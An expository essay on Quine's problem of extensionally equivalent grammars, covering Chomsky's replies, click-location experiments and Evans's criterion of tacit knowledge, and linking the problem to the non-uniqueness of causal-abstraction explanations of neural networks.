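# Quine's problem of equivalent grammars and the non-uniqueness of causal abstractions

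## Grammars that yield the same sentences

Quine's problem of equivalent grammars concerns what could show, or make it true, that a speaker follows one set of grammatical rules rather than another that allows exactly the same sentences. The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised it in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), against linguists who held that speakers have one particular set of rules unconsciously in mind. The British philosopher Gareth Evans answered in 1981 that the right rules are the ones whose structure matches the causal structure behind the speaker's abilities. The same problem has since arisen in research on artificial neural networks. Researchers use a method called causal abstraction to find out which algorithm a network runs, by checking whether interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects. In work from 2025 and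 2026, several incompatible algorithms passed that check on the same network.

### Strings and trees

A grammar, in Quine's sense, is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language. A language usually has infinitely many sentences, and a finite set of rules can generate them because some rules apply to their own results. Suppose an English sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and a verb phrase is either a lone verb such as "left" or a verb followed by "that" and another sentence. These rules yield "the guard said that the clerk thought that the visitor left", and there is no longest sentence because one can always add "the guard said that" to the front.

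The rules also divide each sentence into parts, and those parts into smaller ones. Linguists draw this division as a tree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011), a tree has a point, called a node, for each unit of the sentence, and a line leads up from each unit to the larger unit that immediately contains it. In "The guard checked my pass", "my pass" is a unit but "guard checked" is not. On one common analysis, the passive sentence "My pass was checked by the guard" forms when "my pass" moves to the front as a unit, so the choice of units affects other parts of the theory.

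Two grammars can agree on every string and disagree on almost every tree. The smallest example needs a language whose only word is "a". Write S for "sentence". One grammar has the rules "S becomes aS" and "S becomes a"; call it right-branching, because its units nest towards the right. The left-branching grammar has the rules "S becomes Sa" and "S becomes a". To build a sentence, start with S and apply rules until no S remains:

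| | Right-branching: S becomes aS or a | Left-branching: S becomes Sa or a |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S | S |
| Apply the longer rule | aS | Sa |
| Apply the longer rule again | aaS | Saa |
| Apply "S becomes a" | aaa | aaa |
| Tree, with brackets around each S | (a (a (a))) | (((a) a) a) |

In both grammars a string of *n* letters takes *n* − 1 applications of the longer rule and one application of "S becomes a". Both therefore yield exactly the strings a, aa, aaa and so on. But their trees are mirror images. The only two-letter unit in "aaa" is the last two letters in the right-branching grammar and the first two in the left-branching grammar.

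Quine called two systems of grammar extensionally equivalent when they determine the same infinite set of well-formed sentences. Linguists tend to call such grammars "weakly equivalent". In a guest post on the two notions, Hagen Blix and Adina Williams reserve "strongly equivalent" for grammars that also assign the same structures to the strings. They add that most syntacticians do not much care whether two grammars are weakly equivalent. That is understandable if syntacticians want to know about the structures, but it leaves open how they would discover them. If a speaker of the "a" language accepts every string of a's and rejects everything else, a linguist could record those verdicts forever and learn nothing about how the a's are grouped.

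### Functions and algorithms

Computation has the same two layers. Rapaport's *What Is Computation?* defines a function, taken extensionally, as a set of input-output pairs, no two of which have the same first element. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and one function can have many algorithms. To add three numbers, for example, one procedure adds the first two and then the third, while another adds the last two and then the first. Given 2, 3 and 5, both return 10, but the first gets 5 as its intermediate sum and the second gets 8. The difference is again one of bracketing, but here it is visible in the intermediate sums.

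Sorting is the textbook case, and Yanofsky uses it in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2006). Mergesort cuts a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items on one side of it and the larger ones on the other, and then sorts each side. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, mergesort produces the sorted halves (1, 3) and (2, 4) before merging them. Quicksort, if it picks the 3, instead puts 1 and 2 on one side and 4 on the other. The finished lists are identical, but anyone who could stop the programs partway could easily tell them apart. Yanofsky also notes that whether two programs compute the same function is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure answers the question for every pair. Even showing that two rivals are extensionally equivalent can therefore be difficult.

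Saying when two programs run the same algorithm is even harder. In *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no precise equivalence relation on programs captures the intuitive notion. People can reasonably disagree about particular pairs, and the answer can depend on what one wants the algorithm for. They also give chains of modifications that turn one algorithm into a quite different one, in steps so small that it is hard to say where the difference came in. This vagueness matters little when two procedures compute clearly different intermediate values, as the two ways of adding do. But it gives reason to doubt that "the algorithm this system runs" always refers to exactly one thing.

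### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a function made of many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Under this rule, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0 has activation 2 when its inputs are 3 and 4, and activation 0 when they are 1 and 4. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the output. Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random ones, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on many examples, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to shrink the difference. The smallest networks that researchers study have a few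 dozen weights or fewer, while a large language model, trained to predict the next piece of a text, has billions.

That comparison covers only outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score even if they compute them differently. A good score therefore does not show which algorithm, if any, a network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide such an explanation into *what* the algorithm is and *where* in the network it sits. For instance, a vision network might recognise rectangles because some groups of neurons detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles.

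Researchers looking for the algorithm a neural network implements can read every weight and activation, set any activation to any value, and rerun the network as often as they like. Linguists have no such access to a speaker of English. If two algorithms still explain a small network equally well, a shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

Two accounts can fit the available evidence equally well for either of two reasons, which people often confuse. In what philosophers call underdetermination, there is a fact about which account is correct, but the available evidence doesn't establish it. For example, someone who sees only sorted lists cannot tell whether mergesort or quicksort produced them, but one of the two did, and inspecting the running program would show which. In what they call indeterminacy, there is no such fact, so no further evidence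 could settle the question.

Temperature scales can differ in ways that reflect no fact about temperature. Johnson, in *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics*, takes temperature in the everyday sense, where only the relative sizes of temperature differences matter and absolute zero plays no part. On the Celsius scale, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. Neither scale is right about the ratio, because it depends on where each scale puts its zero. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 36 and 18 degrees, which is also a ratio of two. Johnson proposes to treat equivalent grammars in the same way, counting what they all share as real structure and whatever varies among them as notation.

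Johnson counts two grammars as equivalent only when *all* their empirical consequences agree, so generating the same strings is not enough. If the right-branching and left-branching grammars make different predictions about something else, such as how speakers learn or what happens in their heads, they are rival hypotheses, and the grouping of "aaa" is not an artefact like the zero on a thermometer.

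A. W. Moore states the distinction most exactly in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. He considers two accounts that contradict each other but are compatible with the same possible evidence, where one of them is true. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes that one true and the other false, and indeterminate if there is no such fact. Moore's condition concerns all possible evidence, while in looser use "underdetermined" covers any case where the evidence so far does not decide between rival accounts, as with the sorted lists. Moore also points out that the indeterminacy lies in the *choice* between accounts. It may be true that a word refers to rabbits even if no fact favours this description over a systematically different one that fits everything equally well.

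Quine accepted both notions but applied them to different cases. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), he borrows an example of rival physical theories from Henri Poincaré. One theory describes an infinite space in which rigid bodies keep their size; the other describes a finite spherical space in which bodies shrink as they move away from the centre. Every possible observation fits both. Quine was prepared to believe that, in this case, there is more to reality than people can detect. But he wrote that the indeterminacy of translation between languages "has nothing to do with inaccessible facts and human limitations", because a theory of meaning can be right or wrong only about speakers' dispositions to observable behaviour.

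Quine held that there is a fact of the matter only where there is a physical difference, which can be inside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* illustrates this with his remark about belief in the essential nobility of man. In some people such a belief is hard to tell from lip service, and there may be nothing in the person's nervous system, and so nothing in what the person does or would do, that settles which it is. In that case there is no fact about whether the person believes it. Most beliefs, however, are real states of the nerves, even when nobody can describe them in those terms.

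It is not obvious which side of the line grammar falls on. In *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy*, Martin and Smith (1974) separate the claim that all possible evidence supports more than one translation from the much stronger claim that there is nothing for a translation to be right or wrong about. They find parallel claims about syntactic structure in Quine's 1970 article. They observe that one can be an outright realist and still think that knowledge of reality will always leave such choices open. Equal evidence for two grammars therefore does not by itself show that there is no fact about which is correct.

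Suppose researchers have read every weight in a neural network, tried every relevant intervention, and found that two incompatible algorithms still pass the test. There may be no fact about which one the network runs. Or the test may have been too easy to pass, and a better account of what it takes to run an algorithm would rule one out. More data of the same kind will not settle which explanation is right.

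### Identifiability

Statisticians call this kind of uniqueness identifiability. A model is identifiable when unlimited observations would determine the values of its unknown quantities. Suppose a machine multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and every observed output is six times the input. Then *a* might be 2 and *b* 3, or *a* might be 1 and *b* 6, and no further observations of input and output would show which pair is right. According to the encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability*, a quantity is identifiable when it has the same value in all the structures that fit the observations equally well. The product of *a* and *b* is therefore identifiable even though the separate factors are not, so observations can still establish a good deal about a model that is not identifiable as a whole.

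Méloux and colleagues extend the term "identifiable" to explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. Two explanations can both be correct if they cover different behaviours or give different levels of detail. They are incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network by the same strategy, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

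A good test score does not show that an explanation is the only one that would pass. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, write that "Validation is not identification", since validation checks whether an explanation passes, while identification requires assumptions under which a pass would single that explanation out. For causal abstraction they list two such assumptions: that the match between network and algorithm holds up under intervention, and that the search for a match finds genuine ones rather than statistical artefacts. They read ten interpretability papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions; eight used a validation score, wholly or in part, as a substitute. The ten were hand-picked and coded by one person, so they are weak evidence about the field at large. A further audit of thirty papers gave similar results, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts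 and publication details, where one would not expect to find such a section.

Identifiability is always relative to a standard, so it does not by itself settle whether there is a fact about which of two rule systems with the same outputs a speaker or a network follows. The totals do not distinguish the two ways of adding three numbers, but the intermediate sum does. Evans's proposal amounts to a stricter standard for grammars, and causal abstraction supplies one for networks. Can a test of inner causes establish which rules a speaker or a network follows? If several incompatible algorithms pass that test on the same network, has causal abstraction answered Quine's question, turned it into a different one, or left it open?

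## Quine's case: two Danish schools and the parts of "ABC"

Quine begins his article with an invented case. In Denmark, boys at one school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar that leans on the Latin grammarians, and boys at another learn it from the more streamlined grammar of the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine supposes that the two grammars are extensionally equivalent, though he admits that the real ones differ at some points. The boys all end up sounding alike, and nobody could tell which school a boy went to from the sentences he accepts.

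The boys still differ, and Quine describes the difference with the words *fit* and *guide*. A rule *fits* behaviour that it truly describes, so both grammars fit all the boys. A rule *guides* behaviour that it helps to cause, so each grammar guides only the boys who learned it. Both grammars also fit native speakers of English, but neither guides them, except through whatever they remember from grammar lessons at school.

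Quine grants that people who accept the same sentences can still differ in ways that matter to grammar. The two boys differ in this way, and anyone could find out how by looking at their textbooks or asking them to recite a rule. He asks what such a difference could amount to among people who grew up speaking English and have no rules to recite.

### Rules that nobody can state

Quine's definition of guiding also requires that people know the rule and can state it. The schoolboys meet this condition, but a rule can affect how someone speaks even if he can't state it. Suppose one of the boys moves to London and over thirty years forgets every rule in his textbook, but still speaks exactly as before. The rules shaped his habits, and whatever they left behind in his brain presumably still helps to produce his sentences. By Quine's definition the rules no longer guide him, though it would be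 odd if forgetting their wording were enough to end their influence.

Quine was criticising the view of the American linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers that native speakers follow rules they cannot state. He places this condition midway between merely fitting a rule and being fully guided by it. If speakers do follow such rules, two extensionally equivalent grammars need not be equally correct, because the right one is the one that speakers somehow have in mind. Grammarians used to treat trees as scaffolding, which each could put up in his own way as long as it produced the right sentences. On Chomsky's view, linguists also have to get the trees right.

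Quine agrees that speakers have some unconscious habit of building sentences in a treelike way, since nobody could have learned infinitely many sentences one at a time. He also doesn't object to saying that speakers unconsciously conform to rules, if this means only that their behavior fits the rules, as the motion of falling bodies fits the law of falling bodies. But he doubts that speakers unconsciously prefer one system of unconscious rules to another that yields the same sentences.

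Quine argues that the new doctrine has content only if quite different grammars of comparable simplicity can yield the same sentences. If every alternative were hopelessly complicated, all speakers would have to share the simple grammar, and linguists could find it as they did before, by choosing the simplest grammar that yields the right sentences. Quine finds it easy to believe that comparably simple rivals exist, because in mathematics different sets of axioms can yield the same theorems. The right-branching and left-branching grammars for strings of a's are one such pair of grammars, with two short rules each.

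### Evidence beyond accepting sentences

Quine argues that if it makes sense to say that one grammar and not its equivalent implicitly guides a speaker, the claim must connect somehow with the speaker's dispositions to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances. For him, a disposition always involves a circumstance. Solubility is the disposition to dissolve when in water, and the notion would be useless if it meant the overall probability of dissolving. He makes this point against Chomsky, who had dismissed verbal dispositions because he was about as unlikely to say any particular English sentence as any particular Japanese one. Quine meant people's dispositions to respond with assent, dissent or bewilderment when someone offers them a sentence.

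Speakers' verdicts on strings cannot decide between equivalent grammars, but Quine suggests that their other dispositions might. Speakers may be ready to turn a sentence into some related forms but not others, or to draw some conclusions from it but not others. Quine gives no example, but "The guard checked my pass" can serve as one. One grammar might divide it into "the guard checked" and "my pass", and another into "the guard" and "checked my pass". A speaker who hears "The guard checked my pass, and the clerk did too" infers that the clerk checked my pass. The word "did" stands in for "checked my pass", which is some reason to think that the speaker treats those three words as a unit.

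The speaker's inference is evidence for one division over the other. The speaker's judgment that the longer sentence is good English is not, because two extensionally equivalent grammars both yield that sentence. Even the inference isn't conclusive. A supporter of the other division could add a rule by which "did" takes its meaning from pieces of two different units. Scientists would count the added clumsiness against the theory, but it would not refute it. English also has constructions that support the other division. In "The guard checked, and the clerk stamped, my pass", "the guard checked" behaves like a unit. A linguist would have to weigh the two constructions against each other, and perhaps allow more than one way of dividing the sentence.

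### Asking the speaker

Quine's own, more abstract example is a language with two extensionally equivalent grammars. In one grammar, the immediate parts of the sentence "ABC" are AB and C, and in the other they are A and BC. According to the doctrine he is examining, the tacit agreement of native speakers makes one division right and the other wrong. How could a linguist find out which is right?

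Quine considers asking the native speakers, which he calls an unimaginative suggestion. A linguist would ask them "Are the real parts of this sentence AB and C?" and count the answers. If translating the question is a worry, suppose the native language is English. The linguist still does not know what the question means, because the inquiry is itself a search for what makes some parts real and others counterfeit, and the test just puts that question to someone else. If a speaker answers "yes", the linguist learns how the speaker responds to the words "real parts", but nothing yet connects that answer with how the speaker forms or understands the sentence.

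Agreement among speakers would not break the circle, though Quine thinks it would deserve attention. He gives the example of the philosopher Arne Næss, who used questionnaires to ask ordinary people about synonymy. Uniform answers might show that people agree about which expressions mean the same, or they might show how people use the word "synonymous", and it is hard to separate the two. Quine sees a similar problem in the work of the psychologist Smith Stevens, who had people judge whether one sound was twice as loud as another. The judgments correlated well with physical measurements. But the listeners might have been making the same mistakes about physical volume, or they might have shared an experience and a way of describing it, or their experiences might have differed while differences in how they used "twice as loud" cancelled this out.

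Quine also mentions an experiment in Geneva that avoided the circle. Léo Apostel and colleagues wanted to know whether people sense a similarity among analytic sentences, those that are true by virtue of meaning alone. They gave people several lists of sentences without titles, one of which contained only sentences that the experimenters considered analytic, and asked them to sort further sentences into the lists. Nobody needed to understand the word "analytic". The outcome was at best indecisive, but the design suggests what a test for "ABC" should look like. It should draw out the grouping without mentioning parts at all. (Researchers have since turned the example into a test on neural networks, in which they can look inside the system for a value that depends on AB or on BC.)

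### A criterion or a denial

Quine stops short of denying that there is any fact about which grammar a speaker follows. He calls Chomsky's doctrine "interesting, certainly, if true", and he allows that an inquiry could convince people that one grammar is implicit in the native mind in a way that its equivalent is not. He thinks this conviction would depend in part on clearer criteria. He was similarly guarded about terms such as "meaning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not dismiss them as meaningless, but thought that they did not merit a place in serious science.

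For Quine, saying that two speakers follow different grammars makes sense only if some disposition distinguishes them. The 1970 article is best read as a demand for a criterion for such claims. Quine would deny that they make sense only if nobody could supply one.

Quine also explains how linguists could manage without the doctrine. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Geach: "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald". The string "Plato was bald" occurs in that sentence but isn't a proper part of it, since the bald man is Plato's teacher. A grammar that marks the proper parts makes it easier to state the rules for building further sentences. Quine calls this a strong argument for trees, and it doesn't depend on what speakers tacitly prefer. He likewise thinks that deep structure, the underlying form from which Chomsky's grammars derived a sentence, might be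 useful without being objective, and that different deep structures might serve different grammatical purposes.

This position is weaker than Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate, according to which no disposition could decide between certain rival translations. He says only that one sort of disposition cannot decide between equivalent grammars, and he names others that might. The two issues meet in his remarks on linguistic universals. If someone reports that the subject-predicate construction occurs in every known language, Quine suspects that linguists may have introduced it themselves by translating those languages into English. To show otherwise, they would need a behavioural test for subjects and predicates, but equivalent grammars can place the subjects and predicates differently.

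Martin and Smith argue that Quine cannot base his case against linguistics on a shortage of evidence, because by his own account physics also goes beyond all possible observation. Another of his complaints, that the things linguists posit explain too little, could distinguish the two sciences. If that is right, the argument about unconscious rules depends on whether they explain anything that a specification of the well-formed sentences does not.

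### Chomsky's replies

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky gave his most direct answer to the requirement that speakers be able to state their rules. He objected that Quine's contrast leaves out an obvious possibility. Behaviour may conform to any number of conceivable rules, while one of them actually explains it, whether or not the person is conscious of that rule. The Dane who forgot his textbook would be an example. Slezak (2007) calls Quine's side of the argument the most persistent objection to the psychological reality of grammars, and traces it through the philosophers Stephen Stich and John Searle to Michael Devitt.

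The reply seems right that a rule might be among the causes of what a person says even if the person cannot put it into words. But it gives no way to recognise which rule explains what the person says. A linguist can deduce that a given string is well formed from either of two equivalent grammars, so that deduction is not enough to make one of them *the* explanation.

Chomsky's broader reply was that linguistics is underdetermined only in the way physics is. Chomsky (1980), in *Rules and representations*, treated the mind's systems of rules as "mental organs" and sought to make their study part of the natural sciences. Physicists also choose between theories that fit all the data so far, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about electrons. On this view, a linguist who prefers one of two equivalent grammars takes an ordinary scientific risk. This is a good answer to anyone who infers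 that there is no fact of the matter just because the evidence is equal, but a less good answer to Quine's 1970 article, where he asks which observations bear on the choice. For many pairs of rival physical theories, a physicist can describe an experiment for which they predict different results, even if it is too expensive to run.

So the reply depends on there being further evidence. Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, a response to a history of cognitive science, writes that speakers' judgments are not the only evidence, and that other evidence might come from "acquisition, aphasia, neuroscience, biochemistry, in fact any source". In the case of "ABC", children might pass through a stage at which they use BC by itself but never AB. This could favour the grammar that divides the sentence into A and BC over its equivalent, though it would not prove that adults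 divide it that way.

He also rejected the idea that a linguist's data are judgments about strings. In the same response, he argues that the structures a grammar yields matter for human language because they, not the strings, connect with thought and speech. He adds that it is unclear what the set of strings would be, since people understand many deviant sentences and use them appropriately. Quine himself had observed that linguists have no prior behavioural test for being well formed, and that they round off their data to keep the grammar simple. If so, "extensionally equivalent" grammars generate the same set of strings, but linguists have partly shaped that set themselves.

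The course notes *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)* quote a text in which Chomsky compares "John is too clever to expect anyone to talk to Bill" with the same sentence without "Bill". In the full sentence, John would do the expecting. In the shorter one, other people would do the expecting, and the talking would be to John. Both sentences are acceptable, so a record of which sentences speakers accept would miss the difference. The inferences speakers make would reveal it, and Quine said that dispositions to make inferences might count, so he and Chomsky were closer on this point than their tone suggests.

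Evidence from other languages is more contentious. Chomsky uses it because he thinks all children start with nearly the same language faculty, which permits only a limited range of grammars. If the best account of Japanese requires a principle that rules out one division of an English sentence, then facts about Japanese bear on English. This inference is sound if the shared faculty exists and linguists have described it correctly. But Quine's remarks on universals apply here, because linguists must first identify the same construction in both languages. That requires an analysis of Japanese, which may have equivalents of its own. Chomsky could answer that scientists always test such assumptions together, and that a set of assumptions that keeps making correct predictions earns some trust. Even so, comparing languages works better as additional evidence for a division than as the only evidence.

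### Clicks in sentences

In the 1960s psychologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to detect the parts of sentences without asking anyone about them. They started from a 1960 report by Peter Ladefoged and Donald Broadbent that people are bad at saying exactly when a short noise, such as a click, occurred during a recorded sentence, though they do better with strings of random digits. Fodor and Bever (1965), in *The psychological reality of linguistic segments*, reasoned that listeners take in a sentence in units, and that a unit resists interruption. A click in the middle of a unit should therefore seem closer to the unit's edge than it really was.

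They recorded thirty sentences and made nine copies of each. One copy had a click at the main break in the sentence, and each of the other eight had one at one of four distances before or after the break. Thirty-six people heard the sentence in one ear and the click in the other, then wrote the sentence down and marked where the click had been. The listeners misplaced the click 80 percent of the time, and 66 percent of those errors were toward the main break. This tendency held for every sentence and every listener. People also located clicks more accurately when the clicks were at the break.

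Speakers often mark a break with a pause or a change of pitch, so something in the sound might have shifted where listeners heard the clicks. Fodor and Bever found the effect even at breaks where the sound did not drop in energy, but pitch or stress could still have caused it. Garrett, Bever and Fodor (1966), in *The active use of grammar in speech perception*, controlled for these by splicing tape. One of their six pairs consisted of "In order to catch his train George drove furiously to the station" and "The reporters assigned to George drove furiously to the station". Both sentences used the same recording of the last six words, but the main break comes before "George" in the first and after "George" in the second. The experimenters placed clicks within "George" or at the start of "drove", and did the equivalent for the other pairs.

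Fodor, Bever and Garrett (1968), in *The Development of Psychological Models for Speech Recognition*, give the number of responses at the two possible breaks:

| Words around which the break moves | Break before these words: clicks marked before / after them | Break after these words: clicks marked before / after them |
|---|---|---|
| George | 9 / 0 | 1 / 11 |
| Anna | 13 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| Hamburg | 11 / 0 | 5 / 11 |
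| drinking liquor | 6 / 0 | 0 / 5 |
| the company | 7 / 2 | 1 / 12 |
| flying planes | 7 / 3 | 3 / 5 |

In eleven of the twelve comparisons, more clicks moved to the break that the grammar predicts. The exception is "Your hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical", where five people marked the click before "Anna" and four after. The difference between the two sentences was statistically significant in four of the six pairs. The numbers are small, but the sound was identical, so the listeners must have supplied the grouping themselves.

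On balance, people seem to misplace the click while they are listening, rather than when they write the sentence down. Merrill Garrett tested this by playing each sentence twice, with clicks in different positions, and asking whether the positions were the same. If people hear clicks as closer to a break than they are, two clicks on opposite sides of it should often seem to coincide. The results went in the predicted direction in ten of twelve comparisons, although none was significant by itself. Holmes and Forster, in *Click location and syntactic structure*, also found that having to reproduce the sentence made no difference to where people placed the clicks.

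The click method has two of the features Quine wanted. It reveals a disposition to observable behaviour in a definite circumstance, and that disposition goes beyond accepting or rejecting strings. It also avoids his circle, much as the Geneva experiment did, because listeners answer a question about a noise, not about the parts of a sentence. The "George" pair is structured like "ABC", with a middle element that belongs with what follows in one sentence and with what precedes it in the other.

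But these are two different sentences, and every sensible grammar of English agrees about where the main break falls in each. The experiment shows that listeners group words, but not which of two equivalent grammars they follow when the grammars divide the same sentence differently. To test that, researchers would have to find a sentence that the two Danish textbooks divide differently and play it, with clicks, to boys from both schools. If the two groups heard the clicks shifted in opposite directions, the textbooks would have affected how the boys hear English. Native speakers could then take the same test. If they consistently heard the clicks shifted in one direction, that would be evidence that the middle condition Quine found so obscure holds for people who cannot state a single rule.

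Click experiments may be too coarse for this. Fodor and colleagues concluded that listeners first divide speech into stretches about the size of a clause, and when Thomas Bever and two colleagues reanalysed the 1965 data, they found that only the boundaries of underlying clauses attracted clicks. "The guard checked my pass" is a single clause, so the method might not show whether "checked" goes with "the guard" or with "my pass". Listeners may also have been grouping the words by meaning, since the two "George" sentences differ in who drove to the station as well as in where the break falls.

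Chomsky was unimpressed by clicks for a different reason. In the text that *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)* quotes, he says that we learn more from the results about the validity of the experiment than about phrase boundaries, because the linguistic evidence for the boundaries is already much stronger. He would rely on clicks where that evidence is indecisive, once the method had proved reliable enough. His view is reasonable for the break before "George drove", but Quine's problem concerns the cases where the usual linguistic evidence is indecisive, which is where an independent measurement would be most useful.

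Even a perfect click experiment would reveal only the parts of a sentence, not the rules Quine asked about. In the early 1960s, it seemed that experiments might reveal the rules too. George Miller and colleagues had people match sentences such as "Jane liked the old woman" with counterparts such as "The old woman was liked by Jane". Matching took longer when the grammar of the time needed two operations to turn one sentence into the other than when it needed one, as if people were carrying out the operations in their heads. By 1968, after reviewing further studies, Fodor and colleagues had concluded that the difficulty of a sentence is not directly related to the number of operations a grammar needs to produce it. Listeners seem to arrive at something like the grammar's trees without applying its rules one by one.

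Chomsky identifies a person's language with the procedure that generates its structures. He notes that two different procedures could in principle generate all the same structures, though he thinks the innate limits on human language may prevent this. If it did happen, neither click experiments nor any other test that detects only how people group words could distinguish the procedures. That would require evidence about the rules themselves, which Evans proposed to look for in a separate inner cause for each rule.

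## Evans's case: a language of one hundred sentences

Evans (1981), in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge*, used a small language to try out the idea that each rule has a separate inner cause. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are one hundred sentences. Every sentence containing "a" is about John, every sentence containing "b" is about Harry, and every sentence containing "F" is about being bald. "Fa" therefore means that John is bald.

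Quine's rival grammars determine which strings are sentences. Evans compared theories of meaning, which also determine what each sentence means by giving the conditions under which it is true. Quine's problem also arises for these theories, because different sets of axioms can assign the same meaning to every sentence. Evans's example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form one hundred sentences. One theory lists one hundred axioms, one for each sentence, such as "'Fa' is true if and only if John is bald". Another has only twenty-one axioms. Ten match each name with a person ("a" denotes John), and ten give the condition for satisfying each predicate (an object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald). The last is a rule for combining them: a sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the object the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

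Someone using the list needs one axiom to find out what "Fa" means, while someone using the structured theory needs three: the axiom for "a", the axiom for "F" and the combining rule. Both arrive at the same meaning for this sentence and for the other ninety-nine. Conversation with a speaker would not reveal which theory, if either, he has in his head.

### States that are not beliefs

Evans rejected the suggestion that speakers believe the axioms without noticing that they do. Wright (1986) retells his example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food avoids it from then on, and people might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. But the rat only avoids the food, while a person with that belief can use it in any number of ways, such as to keep the food away from his family, slip some to an enemy,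 or take small daily doses to build up resistance.

A speaker's state for the name "a" is more like the rat's. It only helps him understand sentences that contain "a". Evans held that the speaker could never put this information "at the service of any other project". The philosopher Stephen Stich made a similar point, which Johnson and Lepore illustrate with an example in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*. Suppose a rich linguist promises a speaker a million dollars if English noun phrases obey a certain rule. They do, and the speaker's own grammar contains the rule. If he believed the rule in the ordinary way, he would conclude that he was about to be rich, but he doesn't.

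Evans kept the term "tacit knowledge" but used it for a state that plays a particular causal role. A speaker can be in that state without being able to state the axiom, or even having the concepts a theorist would use to state it. Evans therefore drops Quine's condition that a speaker must know and be able to state a rule that guides him. The Dane who forgot his textbook can count as guided by its rules if they left behind states that play the right causal role.

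### Evans's criterion

Evans proposed that to tacitly know a theory of meaning is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if and only if he has a disposition such that, for any predicate, if he tacitly knows the condition for satisfying it and hears it joined to "a", he will judge that the sentence is true if and only if John meets that condition. Similarly, he tacitly knows that "F" is satisfied by bald things if and only if he has a disposition such that, for any name, if he tacitly knows whom it denotes and hears it joined to "F", he will judge that the sentence is true if and only if that person is bald.

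If a disposition were only a regularity in behaviour, someone who had memorised the list would pass this test. He knows what all one hundred sentences mean, so he makes the right judgment whenever he hears a predicate joined to "a". The twenty-one axioms would fit him as well as they fit every other speaker, and Evans would have made no progress on Quine's problem.

Evans therefore took dispositions in what he called a "full-blooded" sense. To ascribe a disposition in this sense is to say that an underlying state, presumably of the nervous system, causes the behaviour. The solubility of sugar, for example, is the molecular structure that makes it dissolve, not just the fact that it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water.

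On this reading, the two theories make different claims about what is in the speaker's head. The list requires one hundred states, each explaining why he understands one sentence. Evans took the structured theory to require twenty, one for each name and predicate. Two of these states, the ones for its name and its predicate, help cause his reaction to any sentence, and each state helps cause his reactions to ten sentences.

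One state explains ten abilities only if that same state is active in the exercise of each. Grouping the memoriser's ten separate memories of sentences containing "a" into one large state does not meet this condition, because only one of them is active when he hears "Fa", and he could lose the other nine without affecting his response to that sentence. By Evans's criterion, then, a speaker tacitly knows a theory when each of its axioms corresponds to one state that causally explains every ability whose derivation uses the axiom.

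### Learning and forgetting a name

Evans thought that a complete neurophysiological explanation of how people understand sentences would decide between the theories. Until one arrives, he suggested three kinds of evidence: how people acquire the ability to understand sentences, how they lose it, and what structure they perceive in the sentences they hear. (Evidence from how people revise their understanding, which philosophers often mention alongside these, came later, from Martin Davies.)

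The two theories make quite different predictions about learning and loss:

| Event | Sentences understood afterwards, on the list | Sentences understood afterwards, on the structured theory |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker who knows nine names and ten predicates learns the tenth name from one sentence | 91 | 100 |
| A speaker of the whole language loses one state | 99 | 90 |
| A speaker of the whole language loses two states, for one name and one predicate on the structured theory | 98 | 81 |

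The last figure is 81 because nine names and nine predicates remain. A speaker who had memorised the list could also lose all ten sentences containing "a", but that would take ten separate failures. If he forgot ten of the hundred sentences at random, the chance that they would be exactly the ten containing a single word, whichever word that was, would be about one in 866 billion.

The difference is even larger for someone learning the language from scratch. Ten sentences ("Fa", "Gb", "Hc" and so on) are enough to include every word once. Someone who understands these ten has learned ten sentences according to the list, but might understand all hundred according to the structured theory. A real learner would probably need a few more, because it is hard to work out what each word contributes from a single sentence.

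Everyday experience shows that, at the level of words, people do not speak English from a list, since a person who learns a new colleague's name can immediately understand any number of sentences about her that he has never heard. Patterns of loss are harder to interpret. A patient who stopped recognising the sound of "a" would lose the same ten sentences as one who forgot whom it denotes, though the state that links "a" to John might be intact in the first patient. The pattern is evidence that the ten abilities have a common cause, but it doesn't identify that cause.

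Evans's third kind of evidence is whether speakers hear "Fa" and "Fb" as sharing a part. Someone who had memorised each sentence as a whole would not need to hear them that way. The click experiments were meant to collect evidence of this general kind, but about larger groups of words.

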